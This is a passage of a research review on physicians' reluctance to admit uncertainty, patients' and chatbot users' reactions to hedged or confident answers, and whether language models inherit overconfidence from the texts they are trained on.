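Stress is easier to study than disclosure, and it correlates moderately with discomfort with uncertainty. Iannello, Mottini and colleagues (2017), in *Ambiguity and uncertainty tolerance, need for cognition, and their association with stress*, surveyed 212 hospital physicians in northern Italy. Work stress had a correlation of −0.32 with Geller's seven-item scale and 0.43 with Gerrity's original stress scale. Squared, these correlations mean that the two scores account for about 10% and 18% of the variation in stress. The second figure is partly circular, because a doctor who is stressed by uncertainty is by definition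 stressed by part of the job. Every measure was also a questionnaire, so a doctor having a bad week might have scored worse on all of them.

The two scales had a correlation of −0.47, so they shared only about 22% of their variation. General tolerance of ambiguity and calm about uncertainty in patient care are related, but measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other. Iannello and colleagues left out Gerrity's items on reluctance to disclose because their study wasn't about how doctors deal with other people.

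Researchers also often link these scales to test ordering. Iannello and colleagues cite earlier studies in which doctors with low tolerance for ambiguity tended to order more diagnostic tests. In Meyer's experiment, more confident doctors requested fewer extra tests. Together, these findings suggest that discomfort with uncertainty and overconfidence are different problems, since discomfort may lead a doctor to keep testing when an overconfident doctor would see no need to. Discomfort with uncertainty might even protect some patients from their doctor's overconfidence.

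Discomfort with uncertainty could lead doctors either to gather more evidence or to ignore that evidence is missing. Simpkin and Schwartzstein argue that doctors who want certainty too soon will settle on a diagnosis too early. Either reaction would relieve the discomfort. To find out which is more common, researchers would need to give the same doctors both a questionnaire about discomfort with uncertainty and a calibration test.

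The evidence on withholding information is limited to what doctors said they would do. In Geller's 1993 survey, physicians who would withhold negative genetic test results had lower tolerance for ambiguity, as did those who would make a recommendation to patients about ending a pregnancy after prenatal diagnosis. Withholding a result isn't the same as hiding doubt about it, but both leave the patient with less information.

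### How scores vary with specialty and seniority

Psychiatrists tend to score as the most tolerant of uncertainty. Budner found that students who wanted to enter less structured fields such as psychiatry were more tolerant than those drawn to surgery or obstetrics. Geller and colleagues found the same difference between future psychiatrists and future surgeons among 386 Johns Hopkins students, and their 1993 survey found that practising psychiatrists were more tolerant than the other specialists. Iannello and colleagues found no significant difference between procedure-based specialties, including surgery, and fields such as paediatrics. Their result doesn't contradict the earlier ones because their sample of 18 specialties did not include psychiatry.

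The surveys don't show reluctance growing with training, as we would expect if medicine taught doctors to hide doubt. Among the Johns Hopkins students, tolerance for ambiguity did not change over the four years, and Geller and colleagues concluded that whom a medical school admits may matter more than what it teaches. In Exeter, doctors in their second year after graduation scored about 5 to 6 points higher on TAMSAD than first-, third- and fourth-year students, which is about the same as moving one step towards tolerance on six of the 29 items.

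Gerrity's results are more relevant because they include disclosure. Trainees averaged 14.1 on reluctance to disclose uncertainty to patients and faculty averaged 13.0, a small difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Trainees also scored higher on anxiety, 19.4 against 16.7, a larger gap of nearly two-thirds of a standard deviation. Gerrity and colleagues suggest that trainees may be less willing to show that they lack the right answer because they have less experience and are constantly being evaluated.

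*Physicians' reactions to uncertainty in the context of shared decision making*, a primary care study, also linked more years of formal education to less reluctance. It found that the variables associated with reluctance differed from those associated with anxiety, which is another reason not to use either as a measure of the other.

All these studies compared different people at different stages, so they can't show how anyone changed. Perhaps senior doctors are more open because they have less to lose, or perhaps the least open trainees didn't become faculty. Medical school could also affect students very early, before the first questionnaire. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that each further year of medicine makes doctors more secretive. It better fits Fox's account, in which students gradually learn to live with doubt.

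It is also unclear how much of this reluctance is peculiar to doctors. Gerrity wrote her scales for physicians, so they can't show whether physicians are more reluctant than other people. After Fox published her 1957 essay, schools of law, nursing, social work, business and divinity sent her invitations and asked for copies, so their staff and students evidently recognised the problem. If experts in general are reluctant to admit uncertainty, a language model could have learned this from many kinds of text besides medical writing.

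### Weaknesses in the scales

Stephens, Lazarus and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying validity evidence for uncertainty tolerance scales*, reviewed studies of the four most cited questionnaires: Gerrity's 1990 and 1995 versions, the Tolerance for Ambiguity scale and TAMSAD. They looked for five kinds of evidence that a scale measures what it is supposed to. Gerrity's two versions did best, mainly among practising physicians. The reviewers found no evidence for any of the four on response processes (whether people understand and answer the questions as the designers intended) or on the consequences of using the scores. They advise against using the scales outside research, for instance to make important decisions about people.

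Pedersen and colleagues have since begun to address the first gap by interviewing ten Danish physicians who had just filled in Gerrity's questionnaire. They found no serious misunderstandings but had to change some wording. In Danish, "patient care" suggested nurses' work, and "patient sues" became "patient lodges a complaint."

A deeper problem with TAMSAD is that its single score may combine several different things. *Re-evaluating the factor structure of the Tolerance of Ambiguity of Medical Students* (Hancock, Ukoumunne and colleagues, 2024) analysed the answers of 428 newly qualified British doctors using factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people tend to answer in similar ways. A single group did not fit the answers adequately. Three or five groups fit better, with names such as "Discomfort from uncertainty", "Affinity for complexity" and "Medicine is clear". Disliking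 uncertainty was not simply the opposite of enjoying complex cases.

Even within these groups, the items were only loosely related. Of the 406 possible pairs of items, only five had a correlation above 0.4, and the alphas of the proposed subscales ranged from 0.41 to 0.64. The doctors were also an unusual sample, about 9% of those who had graduated early to work during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, which strained people's tolerance for uncertainty.

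The two items on what patients hear fit poorly into the groups. Factor analysis gives each item a loading on each group, roughly how strongly it belongs there, and the researchers counted loadings above 0.4. The item on acknowledging limits to patients didn't reach 0.4 in any group, in either the three-group or the five-group version. The item on always appearing knowledgeable only just reached it in one group of the three-group version, alongside items such as "To me, medicine is black and white." Both items had loadings below 0.15 on discomfort from uncertainty. So these doctors' discomfort with uncertainty was a poor guide to whether they would admit the limits of their knowledge. A low TAMSAD score is far from enough to conclude that a doctor hides doubt.

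Doctors' discomfort with uncertainty also varies by time and place. The Indiana physicians averaged 18.8 on Gerrity's anxiety scale in 1989, while the Danish ones averaged 12.5 in the winter of 2023–24. Pedersen and colleagues also found that 38% of the Danes had the lowest possible score for reluctance to disclose mistakes to colleagues. They suspect that medical culture has become more open, but think the items may also not be sensitive enough to detect the reluctance that remains. The samples differ in country, wording and recruitment, so progress may not explain the whole gap. Still, a language model trained on several decades of medical writing would have learned from medical cultures with different attitudes to uncertainty.

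### The scale closest to reluctance to say "I don't know"

Gerrity's five items on reluctance to disclose uncertainty to patients come closest to measuring the reluctance this report is about. Budner's and Geller's scales measure temperament, and only two of TAMSAD's 29 items are relevant. Gerrity's scale is also the only one of these with evidence from recorded conversations that doctors who report more reluctance express less uncertainty.

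Even so, most of its items are about opinions. Doctors rate whether physicians should share their doubts about a diagnosis, whether sharing improves the relationship, whether patients would lose confidence, and whether, when unsure about treatment, they would prefer patients not to know. Only one item describes what the doctor does: "I always share my uncertainty with my patients." It is also the item most weakly related to the others. The reluctance the five items share accounted for 28% of the variation in answers to it, compared with 63% for the item on preferring patients not to know. The word "always" may explain this, since even a very open doctor might hesitate to agree.

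The Indiana physicians averaged 13.6, well below the scale's midpoint of 17.5, so on the whole they leaned towards being open about uncertainty. If the scores followed a bell curve, fewer than one in five physicians would have leaned towards concealing it. The true share may be higher, because doctors who dislike admitting doubt to patients may also dislike admitting that reluctance to a researcher.

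No questionnaire of this kind can detect doubt that a doctor ought to feel but doesn't. On the day he sent the forest ranger home, Croskerry could have honestly agreed that he always shared his uncertainty. Gerrity's items also cover only what doctors tell patients, while most of the medical writing that a language model learns from is by professionals for other professionals. The physicians who took bets on Fox's ward were open with one another about their uncertainty.

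## How patients and chatbot users respond to admitted uncertainty

Some doctors keep their doubts to themselves because they expect patients to lose confidence in them. If patients do react that way, chatbot users may too, and so may the raters whose choices help train the models. Models could then learn the same habit from those choices, even if they hadn't learned it from doctors.

### What patients think of a doctor who is unsure

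Johnson, Levenkron and colleagues (1988), in *Does Physician Uncertainty Affect Patient Satisfaction?*, randomly assigned 304 patients waiting for clinic appointments to watch one of five seven-minute videos. In each, a woman with a heart murmur, sent by her dentist, asks a doctor whether she needs antibiotics before dental work, and he eventually prescribes them. The videos are identical except for one minute. The patients then rated the doctor from 1 to 7 on 19 statements, and most also rated how unsure he seemed about the antibiotic.

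| What the doctor does in the minute that differs | Satisfaction | How unsure he seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Voices no doubt | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Leaves the room without saying why, then voices no doubt | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Admits doubt and prescribes anyway | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Admits doubt and checks a textbook in front of the patient | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Admits doubt and checks a computer in front of the patient | 5.0 | 4.1 |

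The doctor who opened a textbook received the lowest satisfaction ratings, about two-thirds of a standard deviation below the doctor who voiced no doubt, even though a doctor in doubt should check. The doctor who left the room for a minute, perhaps to read the same textbook, was rated no lower than the one who voiced no doubt. These ratings suggest that doctors can keep patients more satisfied by looking things up out of their sight.

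The doctor who used a computer scored reliably higher than the one who used a textbook, and not reliably lower than the two who showed no doubt. The novelty of a computer in a consulting room may have helped, since the patients watched the videos in 1986. Johnson and colleagues also asked the patients whether they agreed with the statement from Budner's scale that an expert without a definitive answer probably doesn't know too much. The more strongly patients agreed, the less they liked the doctor who used the textbook or left his doubt unresolved, and the more they liked the one who used the computer.

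The penalties were modest. Even the textbook doctor scored above 4, the midpoint of the scale, and the choice of video accounted for only 7% of the variation in satisfaction. How unsure the doctor seemed accounted for 22%, but a patient who disliked him for some other reason might also have judged him more unsure.

In 2002 Ogden and colleagues asked 66 general practitioners in south-east England and 550 patients how various signs of doubt affect a patient's confidence. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022) includes the results in a review of 19 studies. Patients rated statements such as "I don't know" as more damaging than the doctors did, so these doctors, if anything, worried too little about admitting ignorance. Patients thought it harmless or even helpful for a doctor to look something up in a book, but not to ask a nurse. The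 finding on books conflicts with Johnson's, but Ogden's patients were answering a questionnaire, while Johnson's had just watched a doctor consult a book.

### "I don't know", a list of possibilities and a plan

*Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty* (Bhise, Meyer and Menon, 2018) compared three ways of expressing doubt. Each of 71 parents received one of three accounts of a doctor seeing a child with abdominal pain. The first doctor said they were "not sure" of the diagnosis, the second listed several diseases that could be the cause, and the third named the most likely one. Parents trusted the first doctor less and judged them less competent than the other two, whom they rated about equally.

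All three doctors let the parents know that the diagnosis wasn't settled. But parents who heard "not sure" learned nothing about the illness itself, unlike those who heard a list of possible diseases. They may therefore have been reacting to the lack of information more than to the doubt. The groups were also small, with about 24 parents in each, and 89% of the parents were women.

Patients may not lose trust in a doctor who explains their doubt. Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, showed 111 members of the British public two versions of a consultation about a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor acknowledged no doubt in one version, but in the other expressed it directly and indirectly and discussed other possible diagnoses.

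Of the 111 participants, 71 (64%) preferred the doctor who expressed doubt. The doubt made them more worried, by 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but their trust was 0.17 points higher on average. The 99% confidence interval for trust ran from −0.30 to 0.65, so any loss of trust was probably less than a third of a point. Many participants liked being better informed, and some said that a patient who heard no mention of cancer might go home wondering whether the doctor had considered it.

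These participants were unusually well educated (about three-quarters had a degree). They also saw both versions before choosing, so they could notice what the more reassuring doctor had left out. Johnson's patients and Bhise's parents each met only one doctor, as patients usually do.

Studies of doctors at work show little sign that patients penalize them for admitting uncertainty. In the clinic recordings described in *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters*, patients were more satisfied when doctors voiced more doubt, though according to Dahm and colleagues, this held only when the doctors also gave information and treated the patient as a partner. They also describe a 2007 study by Epstein's team, who sent simulated patients to 100 doctors and surveyed 4,746 real patients. Doctors who explicitly admitted uncertainty did not get lower ratings for trust or knowledge.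 But according to *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, another review, "I don't know" was the doctors' least common response when simulated patients worried about "something serious." With so few examples, Epstein's team could easily have missed an effect.

There is less evidence that doctors who admit uncertainty keep patients' trust by giving a plan to resolve it. Dahm and colleagues report that planning was associated with trust, but their source is Meyer's 2019 interviews with 18 paediatric clinicians, which show only what clinicians believe about their patients. In *Patients might distrust honest doctors*, Hyde (2026) recommends telling a patient that a new drug will probably work, that it might not, and what the doctor will try next if it doesn't. The advice is sensible, but Hyde doesn't test the wording. In Johnson's experiment, the doctors who used a textbook and those who used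 a computer all resolved their doubt before prescribing, yet one group scored worst and the other scored nearly as well as the doctors who showed no doubt. Evidently, resolving the doubt isn't enough if the way the doctor does it puts the patient off.

Doctors already seem to prefer gentler ways of expressing uncertainty. In *Clinicians' tolerance for uncertainty and communication about uncertainty with older adults*, residents seeing simulated patients often expressed uncertainty, but mostly by implication. Their tolerance for uncertainty was mostly unrelated to how they talked about it, although less tolerant residents offered a follow-up plan more often.

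When a doctor is uncertain, the doctor's manner can affect patients' trust more than the words used. In *Effects of communication about uncertainty and oncologist gender on the physician-patient relationship* (Blanch-Hartigan, van Eeden and colleagues, 2019), former cancer patients in the Netherlands watched videos of an oncologist who expressed high or low uncertainty, either verbally or non-verbally. Non-verbal uncertainty reduced trust and made participants more inclined to seek a second opinion, while verbal uncertainty did neither. A chatbot that answers in text can't hesitate or look away, so this effect may not apply to it.

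### Confident advisers and their mistakes

Patients may judge doctors by how confident they seem because they can't assess the diagnosis themselves. The psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone studied the same problem with financial advice. In the three experiments of *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), college students compared two fictional advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One was moderate and reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and they also thought that adviser knew more. People judge a confident adviser to have been right more often "even when that is not the case," Stone said in Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001).

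The students' mistake is understandable, because telling a calibrated adviser from an overconfident one requires comparing their percentages with the results over many stocks. Suppose one adviser gives each of ten stocks a 70% chance of rising, another gives each 95%, and seven rise. The first was perfectly calibrated and the second was overconfident by 25 points, but both backed the same stocks, and the second sounded better informed.

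Confidence helps a speaker much less when their mistakes are easy to see. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, reports two experiments in which an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. In one of them, as described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, people judged two witnesses to a car accident. The confident witness seemed more credible until participants learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. After that, the unconfident witness seemed more credible.

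MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude from later experiments that people treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they have evidence of how closely the two are related for that speaker. This fits Price and Stone's result if their students found it too hard to work out each adviser's calibration from a list of percentages, which is much harder to interpret than one exposed mistake.

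Some people are wary of very confident advisers even when they haven't seen them make a mistake. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think more reflectively rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation itself seems very certain. Advisers who made several predictions could also appear more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more. A doctor or chatbot might therefore gain credibility by expressing confidence in some answers and doubt about others.

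### How chatbot users treat boosters, hedges and plain answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how people use a model's expressions of confidence. Participants played a trivia game with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. The questions asked for obscure capital cities, so that people would have to judge mainly by Marvin's wording. In the first experiment, 25 people saw only the opening words of each answer, such as "I think it's", and chose either to rely on Marvin or to look up the answer later.

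Participants relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the answer began with a booster, such as "I'm certain it's". When it began with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Surprisingly, they also relied on answers with neither nearly 90% of the time. The real models that Zhou and colleagues tested rarely expressed confidence or uncertainty unless asked, so most of their answers would have sounded confident to these participants.

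People who look up a hedged answer are using the hedge as intended, and they may still think well of the chatbot that gave it. Zhou and colleagues measured whether people relied on the answers, not whether they liked or trusted the chatbot. But a company that judged its chatbot by how often users accepted its answers would count every check as a failure, and so would have a reason to remove useful hedges.

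In the next experiments, three new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds each and got feedback after every decision. Relying on a correct answer earned one point, relying on a wrong answer lost one, and looking up the answer instead scored zero. For the first group, Marvin always put boosters on correct answers and hedges on wrong ones, and people made the right decision 97% of the time.

For the second group, Marvin worded five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds, then matched its wording perfectly to its accuracy for the last 30. This group made the right decision 76% of the time in the early rounds and only 86% in the later ones. For the third group, Marvin instead hedged five correct answers in the early rounds. That group did worse in those rounds, at 66%, but reached 98% later.

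Zhou and colleagues say the second group relied too much on boosted answers early on, because they accepted 81% of them when only 66% were correct. But under the game's rules, accepting an answer with a 66% chance of being right gains 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, while looking it up gains nothing. People who couldn't tell which boosted answers were wrong would therefore have had the highest average score by accepting them all.

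The later rounds are more worrying. The second group relied on hedged answers only 9% of the time, so most of their later mistakes were probably the opposite one, looking up boosted answers that were right. Marvin, like Tenney's confident witness, had lost credibility through its confident errors, and 30 rounds of reliable wording didn't fully restore it. The groups were small, though, and the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants, so these figures may not hold for users in general.

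### Which hedges people heed

Reliance on boosted answers can fall below 90%. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave similar questions to 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person answered half in English and half in the other language. Participants relied on boosted answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

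People also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a hedge is a weaker sign of doubt. When asked to express its confidence, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used weak expressions such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers, compared with about 4% of its English ones. But Japanese readers discounted the extra hedges, which therefore protected them less than an English speaker might expect. English-speaking users would probably also learn to discount hedges if a chatbot hedged every answer.

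To estimate the danger, Rathi and colleagues multiplied how often people relied on boosted answers by how often GPT-4o's boosted answers were wrong:

English: 0.663 × 0.113 = 7.5%

Japanese: 0.789 × 0.149 = 11.7%

These are estimates of how often a boosted answer would be both wrong and believed. They are based on the assumption that people believe wrong answers as readily as right ones, which is more plausible for obscure capitals than for subjects people know something about. They also leave out how often the model uses boosters in each language.

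The effects of moderate wording are harder to assess. Zhou and colleagues found that people differed greatly in how they treated phrases between a hedge and a booster, so these phrases don't reliably prompt users to check a model's answers. Yet Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu's team in which a medium level of uncertainty increased users' trust. The phrases that sound most trustworthy may therefore not be the best at prompting people to check.

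First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" may make people check an answer and think less of whoever gave it. In Marvin's study, the hedges included "I'm not certain, but maybe", and people nearly always looked those answers up. In Bhise's study, parents who read about a doctor who was "not sure" thought less of the doctor. Neither team set out to test the effect of the word "I", however, and chatbot users may not react as worried parents do.

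### When admitting doubt costs trust

Admitting doubt is most likely to reduce trust in a speaker when the listener gets no other useful information and never learns whether the speaker was right. A doctor can provide useful information by explaining the possibilities, but has less control over whether patients learn if the diagnosis was right. Suppose sounding sure gains a doctor one unit of trust per diagnosis, 15% of diagnoses are wrong, and patients discover one in ten of those errors. Patients then discover a confident mistake in 1.5% of diagnoses. Sounding sure still increases trust overall unless each discovered mistake reduces it by more than about 67 units (1 ÷ 0.015). If patients discovered every error, the threshold would fall to about 7.

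Chatbot users are often in the same position as these patients, because people tend to ask about things they don't know. Zhou's participants learned after every question whether they had been right to rely on Marvin, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may never find out whether the answer was right. The people who choose between answers for training data may not know which is right either, and if so, they are more like Price and Stone's students than Tenney's participants.

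Admitting uncertainty can protect trust when the truth later comes out. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a fictitious announcement by a health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. When the finding later changed, the authority lost less trust if it had expressed uncertainty at the start.

Patients can also resent a doctor for hiding doubt. In the focus-group study *What Should We Aim for when Addressing Uncertainty from Serious Illness?*, one patient described having end-of-life conversations with her husband because nobody had told them how uncertain her outlook was. "I just wish people would come clean and say they're uncertain," she said. Satisfaction surveys can easily miss this harm, because patients who never learn that their doctor had doubts can't complain that the doctor hid them.

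## What a model learns about confidence from the text it reads

When a doctor tells a patient "I don't know", usually no one writes it down, and a language model can only learn from what people write down. Experts publish what they have found out, and when they don't know something, they mostly write about something else. Their work therefore gives a model many examples of experts answering questions and very few of them saying they don't know.

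Suppose someone asks 100 doctors how to treat a rare disease, and only five know. In person, the other 95 would give some form of "I don't know". But only the five write articles about the disease online, so every text on the subject contains an answer. A model trained on these texts learns to follow the question with an answer, even if it hasn't learned the right one.

None of the 95 has hidden any doubt. This route could make models overconfident even if every expert were perfectly candid, in which case the models would have picked up a publishing habit rather than a reluctance to admit uncertainty. (Nor would filling the gap stop all the mistakes, since Kalai and colleagues have proved that pretraining produces some errors even from text that contains none.)

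### How often medical and scientific writers hedge

Expert writing expresses a lot of doubt, which weakens the argument. For *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008), two linguists marked the hedges in almost 21,000 sentences, and a third settled their disagreements. They treated a sentence as hedged if it left open whether something was true, as when a radiologist writes that a picture "most likely reflects airways disease". *Predicting speculation* gives a count for another set of biomedical articles.

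| Type of text | Sentences | Share with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 6,383 | 13.4% |
| Abstracts of biology papers | 11,871 | 17.7% |
| Full biology papers | 2,670 | 19.4% |
| Further biomedical articles | 5,003 | 15.8% |

A much larger count of radiology reports gave a similar result. Hayes (2009), in *Research quantifies incidence of ‘hedge’ statements in radiology reports*, reports that Stanford researchers used a computer program to search 900,600 reports and found hedges in 30.9% of them. The reports in both counts average about three sentences. If each sentence independently had a 13.4% chance of containing a hedge, about 35% of three-sentence reports (1 − 0.866³) would contain at least one.

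Radiologists who write about reporting style mostly complain that reports hedge too much. *The rules of actionable reporting* distinguishes appropriate expressions of uncertainty from hedges, which it treats as a way to avoid commitment. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* lists fear of legal trouble among the reasons for hedging and advises radiologists to hedge as little as possible. *Radiology reporting* acknowledges that almost all radiologists occasionally hedge. If models had copied radiologists' written habits, we would expect them to hedge too much. But patients' records are private, so models probably see far fewer radiology reports than journal articles.

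Vincze and colleagues note that the conclusions sections of journal articles tend to contain many more uncertain or negative statements than descriptions of methods do. Scientists also write outright that something is unknown, often without using a typical hedge word. According to *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles*, an early hedge-detecting program missed such sentences. Automated counts may therefore miss some of the doubt that experts publish.

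But the doubt in these sentences is nearly always about the state of the field. Fox's medical students worried about whether a gap in their knowledge was their own fault or the field's, while scientists admit only the field's gaps in their papers. A language model is often ignorant of something that somebody has already worked out and written down, such as the right dose, because it didn't retain it. Expert writing has plenty of examples of people admitting that nobody knows something, but almost none of people admitting that they don't know what others in their field do.

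I think this is the most plausible version of the argument, and high hedge counts neither refute nor confirm it. None of the counts separates the two kinds of ignorance or covers textbooks, treatment guidelines or exam answers, where writers may hedge less.

A model that perfectly copied the hedges in scientific papers would express doubt where the researchers were unsure, which is not necessarily where its own answers are likely to be wrong. It could hedge as often as a good scientist and still have poor discrimination, meaning its hedges would not reliably separate its wrong answers from its right ones.

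### Whether models copy the hedges in human writing

Ulmer and colleagues counted hedges, boosters and percentages in four collections of text, none of them medical: 10,000 news articles, 1,000 scientific papers, 50,000 Reddit comments and 500 books. The frequency of all three varied with the type of text. For example, 100% was especially common in news articles, often in quotations from people expressing complete certainty, while 50% was more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. What a model learns about how people express confidence could therefore depend on the mix of text it is trained on.

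The team also took 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets, collections of sample requests and answers that developers use in post-training. Boosters outnumbered hedges in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. In every dataset except Aya, though, the researchers classed most of the expressions as neutral or ambiguous.

The boosters' lead also depends on what counts as a booster. Ulmer's list includes ordinary words such as "will", "fact" and "evidence", so "the patient will need a blood test" would count as a confident claim. It also includes "likely", which Vincze's linguists marked as a hedge. Word lists also don't account for context. The word "or" expressed uncertainty in 98% of its uses in Vincze's radiology reports ("viral or reactive airways disease"), but in only 9% in the biology abstracts.

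Ulmer and colleagues then asked six commercial models questions from a range of academic subjects and checked whether the expressions most common in human text were also the most common in the models' answers. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of expressions that the two sources rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau was between 0.33 and 0.53, so human text and model answers ranked about 67% to 77% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation for percentages was weaker, from 0.06 to 0.47.

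We would expect this correlation if models learn how to express doubt from human text, but it's weak evidence about overconfidence. "May" is more common than "ostensibly" in almost any English writing, so a model's answers would correlate with these collections even if the model had never trained on them. Ulmer and colleagues don't know whether it had. Two writers can also prefer the same hedges in the same order while one of them hedges ten times as often.

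In another, more informative experiment, they asked the models 250 trivia questions while assigning them different roles. In a neutral setting, most models expressed their confidence in words or in numbers, or not at all. When a model played a citizen answering a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. The questions were the same, so the models' knowledge hadn't changed. Developers probably didn't train the models to address monarchs, and the models had probably learned from human writing that people speak carefully to their superiors. So models can probably pick up from text a habit of expressing doubt for social reasons, though here the habit made them sound less sure, and it isn't specific to experts.

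Models can also use more hedging language than people do. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It distinguished expressions that tie a claim to evidence or a degree of likelihood from "performed" hesitancy, which sounds doubtful but gives no grounds.

| Writer | Evidence-based expressions per 100 sentences | Performed hesitancy per 100 sentences |
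|---|---|---|
| Experts | 28 | 6 |
| Non-experts | 18 | 6 |
| Models | 24 | 11 |

The models also left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with 2.7% for experts. They used performed hesitancy at twice the rate of either group, which they would not have done if they had simply reproduced the average habits of human writers. Part of the excess may come from Bakhshi's prompt, which told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty. A language model also did the counting, without a full check against human judgement. Still, the models could evidently produce plenty of phrases for doubt. If Bakhshi is right, they had difficulty using them where there was something specific to doubt.

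### Tracing a stated confidence back to training texts

Word counts can't show which training texts affected a particular answer. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) introduced a method for this called TracVC (Tracing Verbalized Confidence). It requires access to a model's training data, which most companies keep secret, so they mainly used OLMo, a family of models with public training data. They wanted to know whether a model's stated confidence is influenced more by texts about the question's subject or by texts about confidence itself.

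The method has four steps:

1. **Get an answer and a confidence.** The researchers ask the model a factual question, then ask for the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that its answer is correct.
2. **Retrieve training texts.** A search engine finds the ten training texts that best match the words of the question and answer (content texts), and the ten that best match the words of the request for a probability and the model's reply (confidence texts). It searches the pretraining and post-training data separately.
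3. **Compare gradients.** A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how a small change to each of a model's parameters would affect the probability it gives to a text. The researchers compute one gradient for each training text and one for the exchange in step 1, using only the parameters that represent the input tokens. They then measure how closely the two gradients point in the same direction:

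   influence = (gradient of text · gradient of exchange) ÷ (length of first gradient × length of second gradient)

A score of 1 means that training on the text would push these parameters in exactly the direction that makes the exchange more probable, and a score of 0 means that the two directions are unrelated. The researchers compare every content text with every confidence text, which makes 100 comparisons per question for each set of training data. They then divide the number of comparisons in which the content text scores higher by the number in which the confidence text does.

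A ratio above 1 means that content texts usually had more influence. Over five sets of questions, the ratio was 1.42 for OLMo2-7B (7 billion parameters), 0.78 for the larger OLMo2-13B, and 1.16 for the older OLMo-7B. Content texts had more influence in about 59% of the comparisons for OLMo2-7B and 44% for OLMo2-13B.

In one case, when OLMo-7B stated its confidence about the question "What genre is Foxy Brown?", texts that matched only the wording about confidence had influence scores above 0.3. Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

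That conclusion may be right, but TracVC doesn't establish it. The gradient in step 3 is for the whole exchange, including the question and answer, not just the stated confidence. When the researchers left out the stated confidence, the ratios barely changed, to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. They present this as a sign the method is robust, but it also means the ratio hardly depends on the stated confidence, which the method is supposed to explain.

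The search in step 2 is also crude. It matches words, so it can miss relevant texts that use different words and pick up irrelevant ones that contain "confidence". A text can also cover both a subject and how sure to be of it, like a medical article that discusses the strength of its own evidence. Xia and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say they didn't check their scores against other ways of estimating influence.

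They suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns in language, but they tested only one larger model, and its post-training data differed from the smaller models'. The ratio also doesn't measure calibration, because a model could draw mainly on texts about the subject and still be badly overconfident, particularly if those texts all sounded sure.

TracVC doesn't identify who wrote the influential texts, which is its biggest gap for the question of inheritance. A text about confidence could come from a doctor, a statistics course or an argument on a forum. The method also only estimates what training on a text would do, and testing that estimate requires training a model on the text.

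### What happens when a model trains on self-doubt

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on everyday expressions of self-doubt. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a single belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes how a person reacts to events, explains them and decides whether to try.

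The team collected 173 everyday situations, such as a late bus, and paired them with questions like "What went through your mind?" to make 343 prompts. GPT-4o wrote six short first-person replies to each prompt, one for each of six beliefs: being incapable, worthless or unlovable, and the three opposites. The researchers then trained a separate version of a model on each belief's replies, adjusting only a small set of added parameters.

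A test of the effect on admitting ignorance used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with "I don't know" added as an option. The analysis included only questions that both the "incapable" and the "capable" version answered correctly without that option. Across five pairs of trained models, the incapable versions gave "I don't know" an average probability of 9.8% to 20.3%, compared with 3.1% to 4.4% for the capable versions. Depending on the pair, the incapable version was 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose it.

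Without the extra option, the two versions' accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points, so their knowledge was about equal. They also weren't just repeating a phrase, since "I don't know" appeared in only 4 of the 343 incapable replies, and in 5 of the replies written from the belief of being worthless, which had a smaller effect on abstention. Only three of the 173 situations involved knowledge or being tested. The models had learned something more general from the replies, and it carried over to factual questions that looked nothing like them.

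Some of this effect came from training on negative beliefs in general. Training on the other two negative beliefs usually raised abstention too, and in Gemma-4-E4B the increase was more than half as large as the increase from training on incapability. Stated confidence was lower after training on any of the negative beliefs than after training on its opposite.

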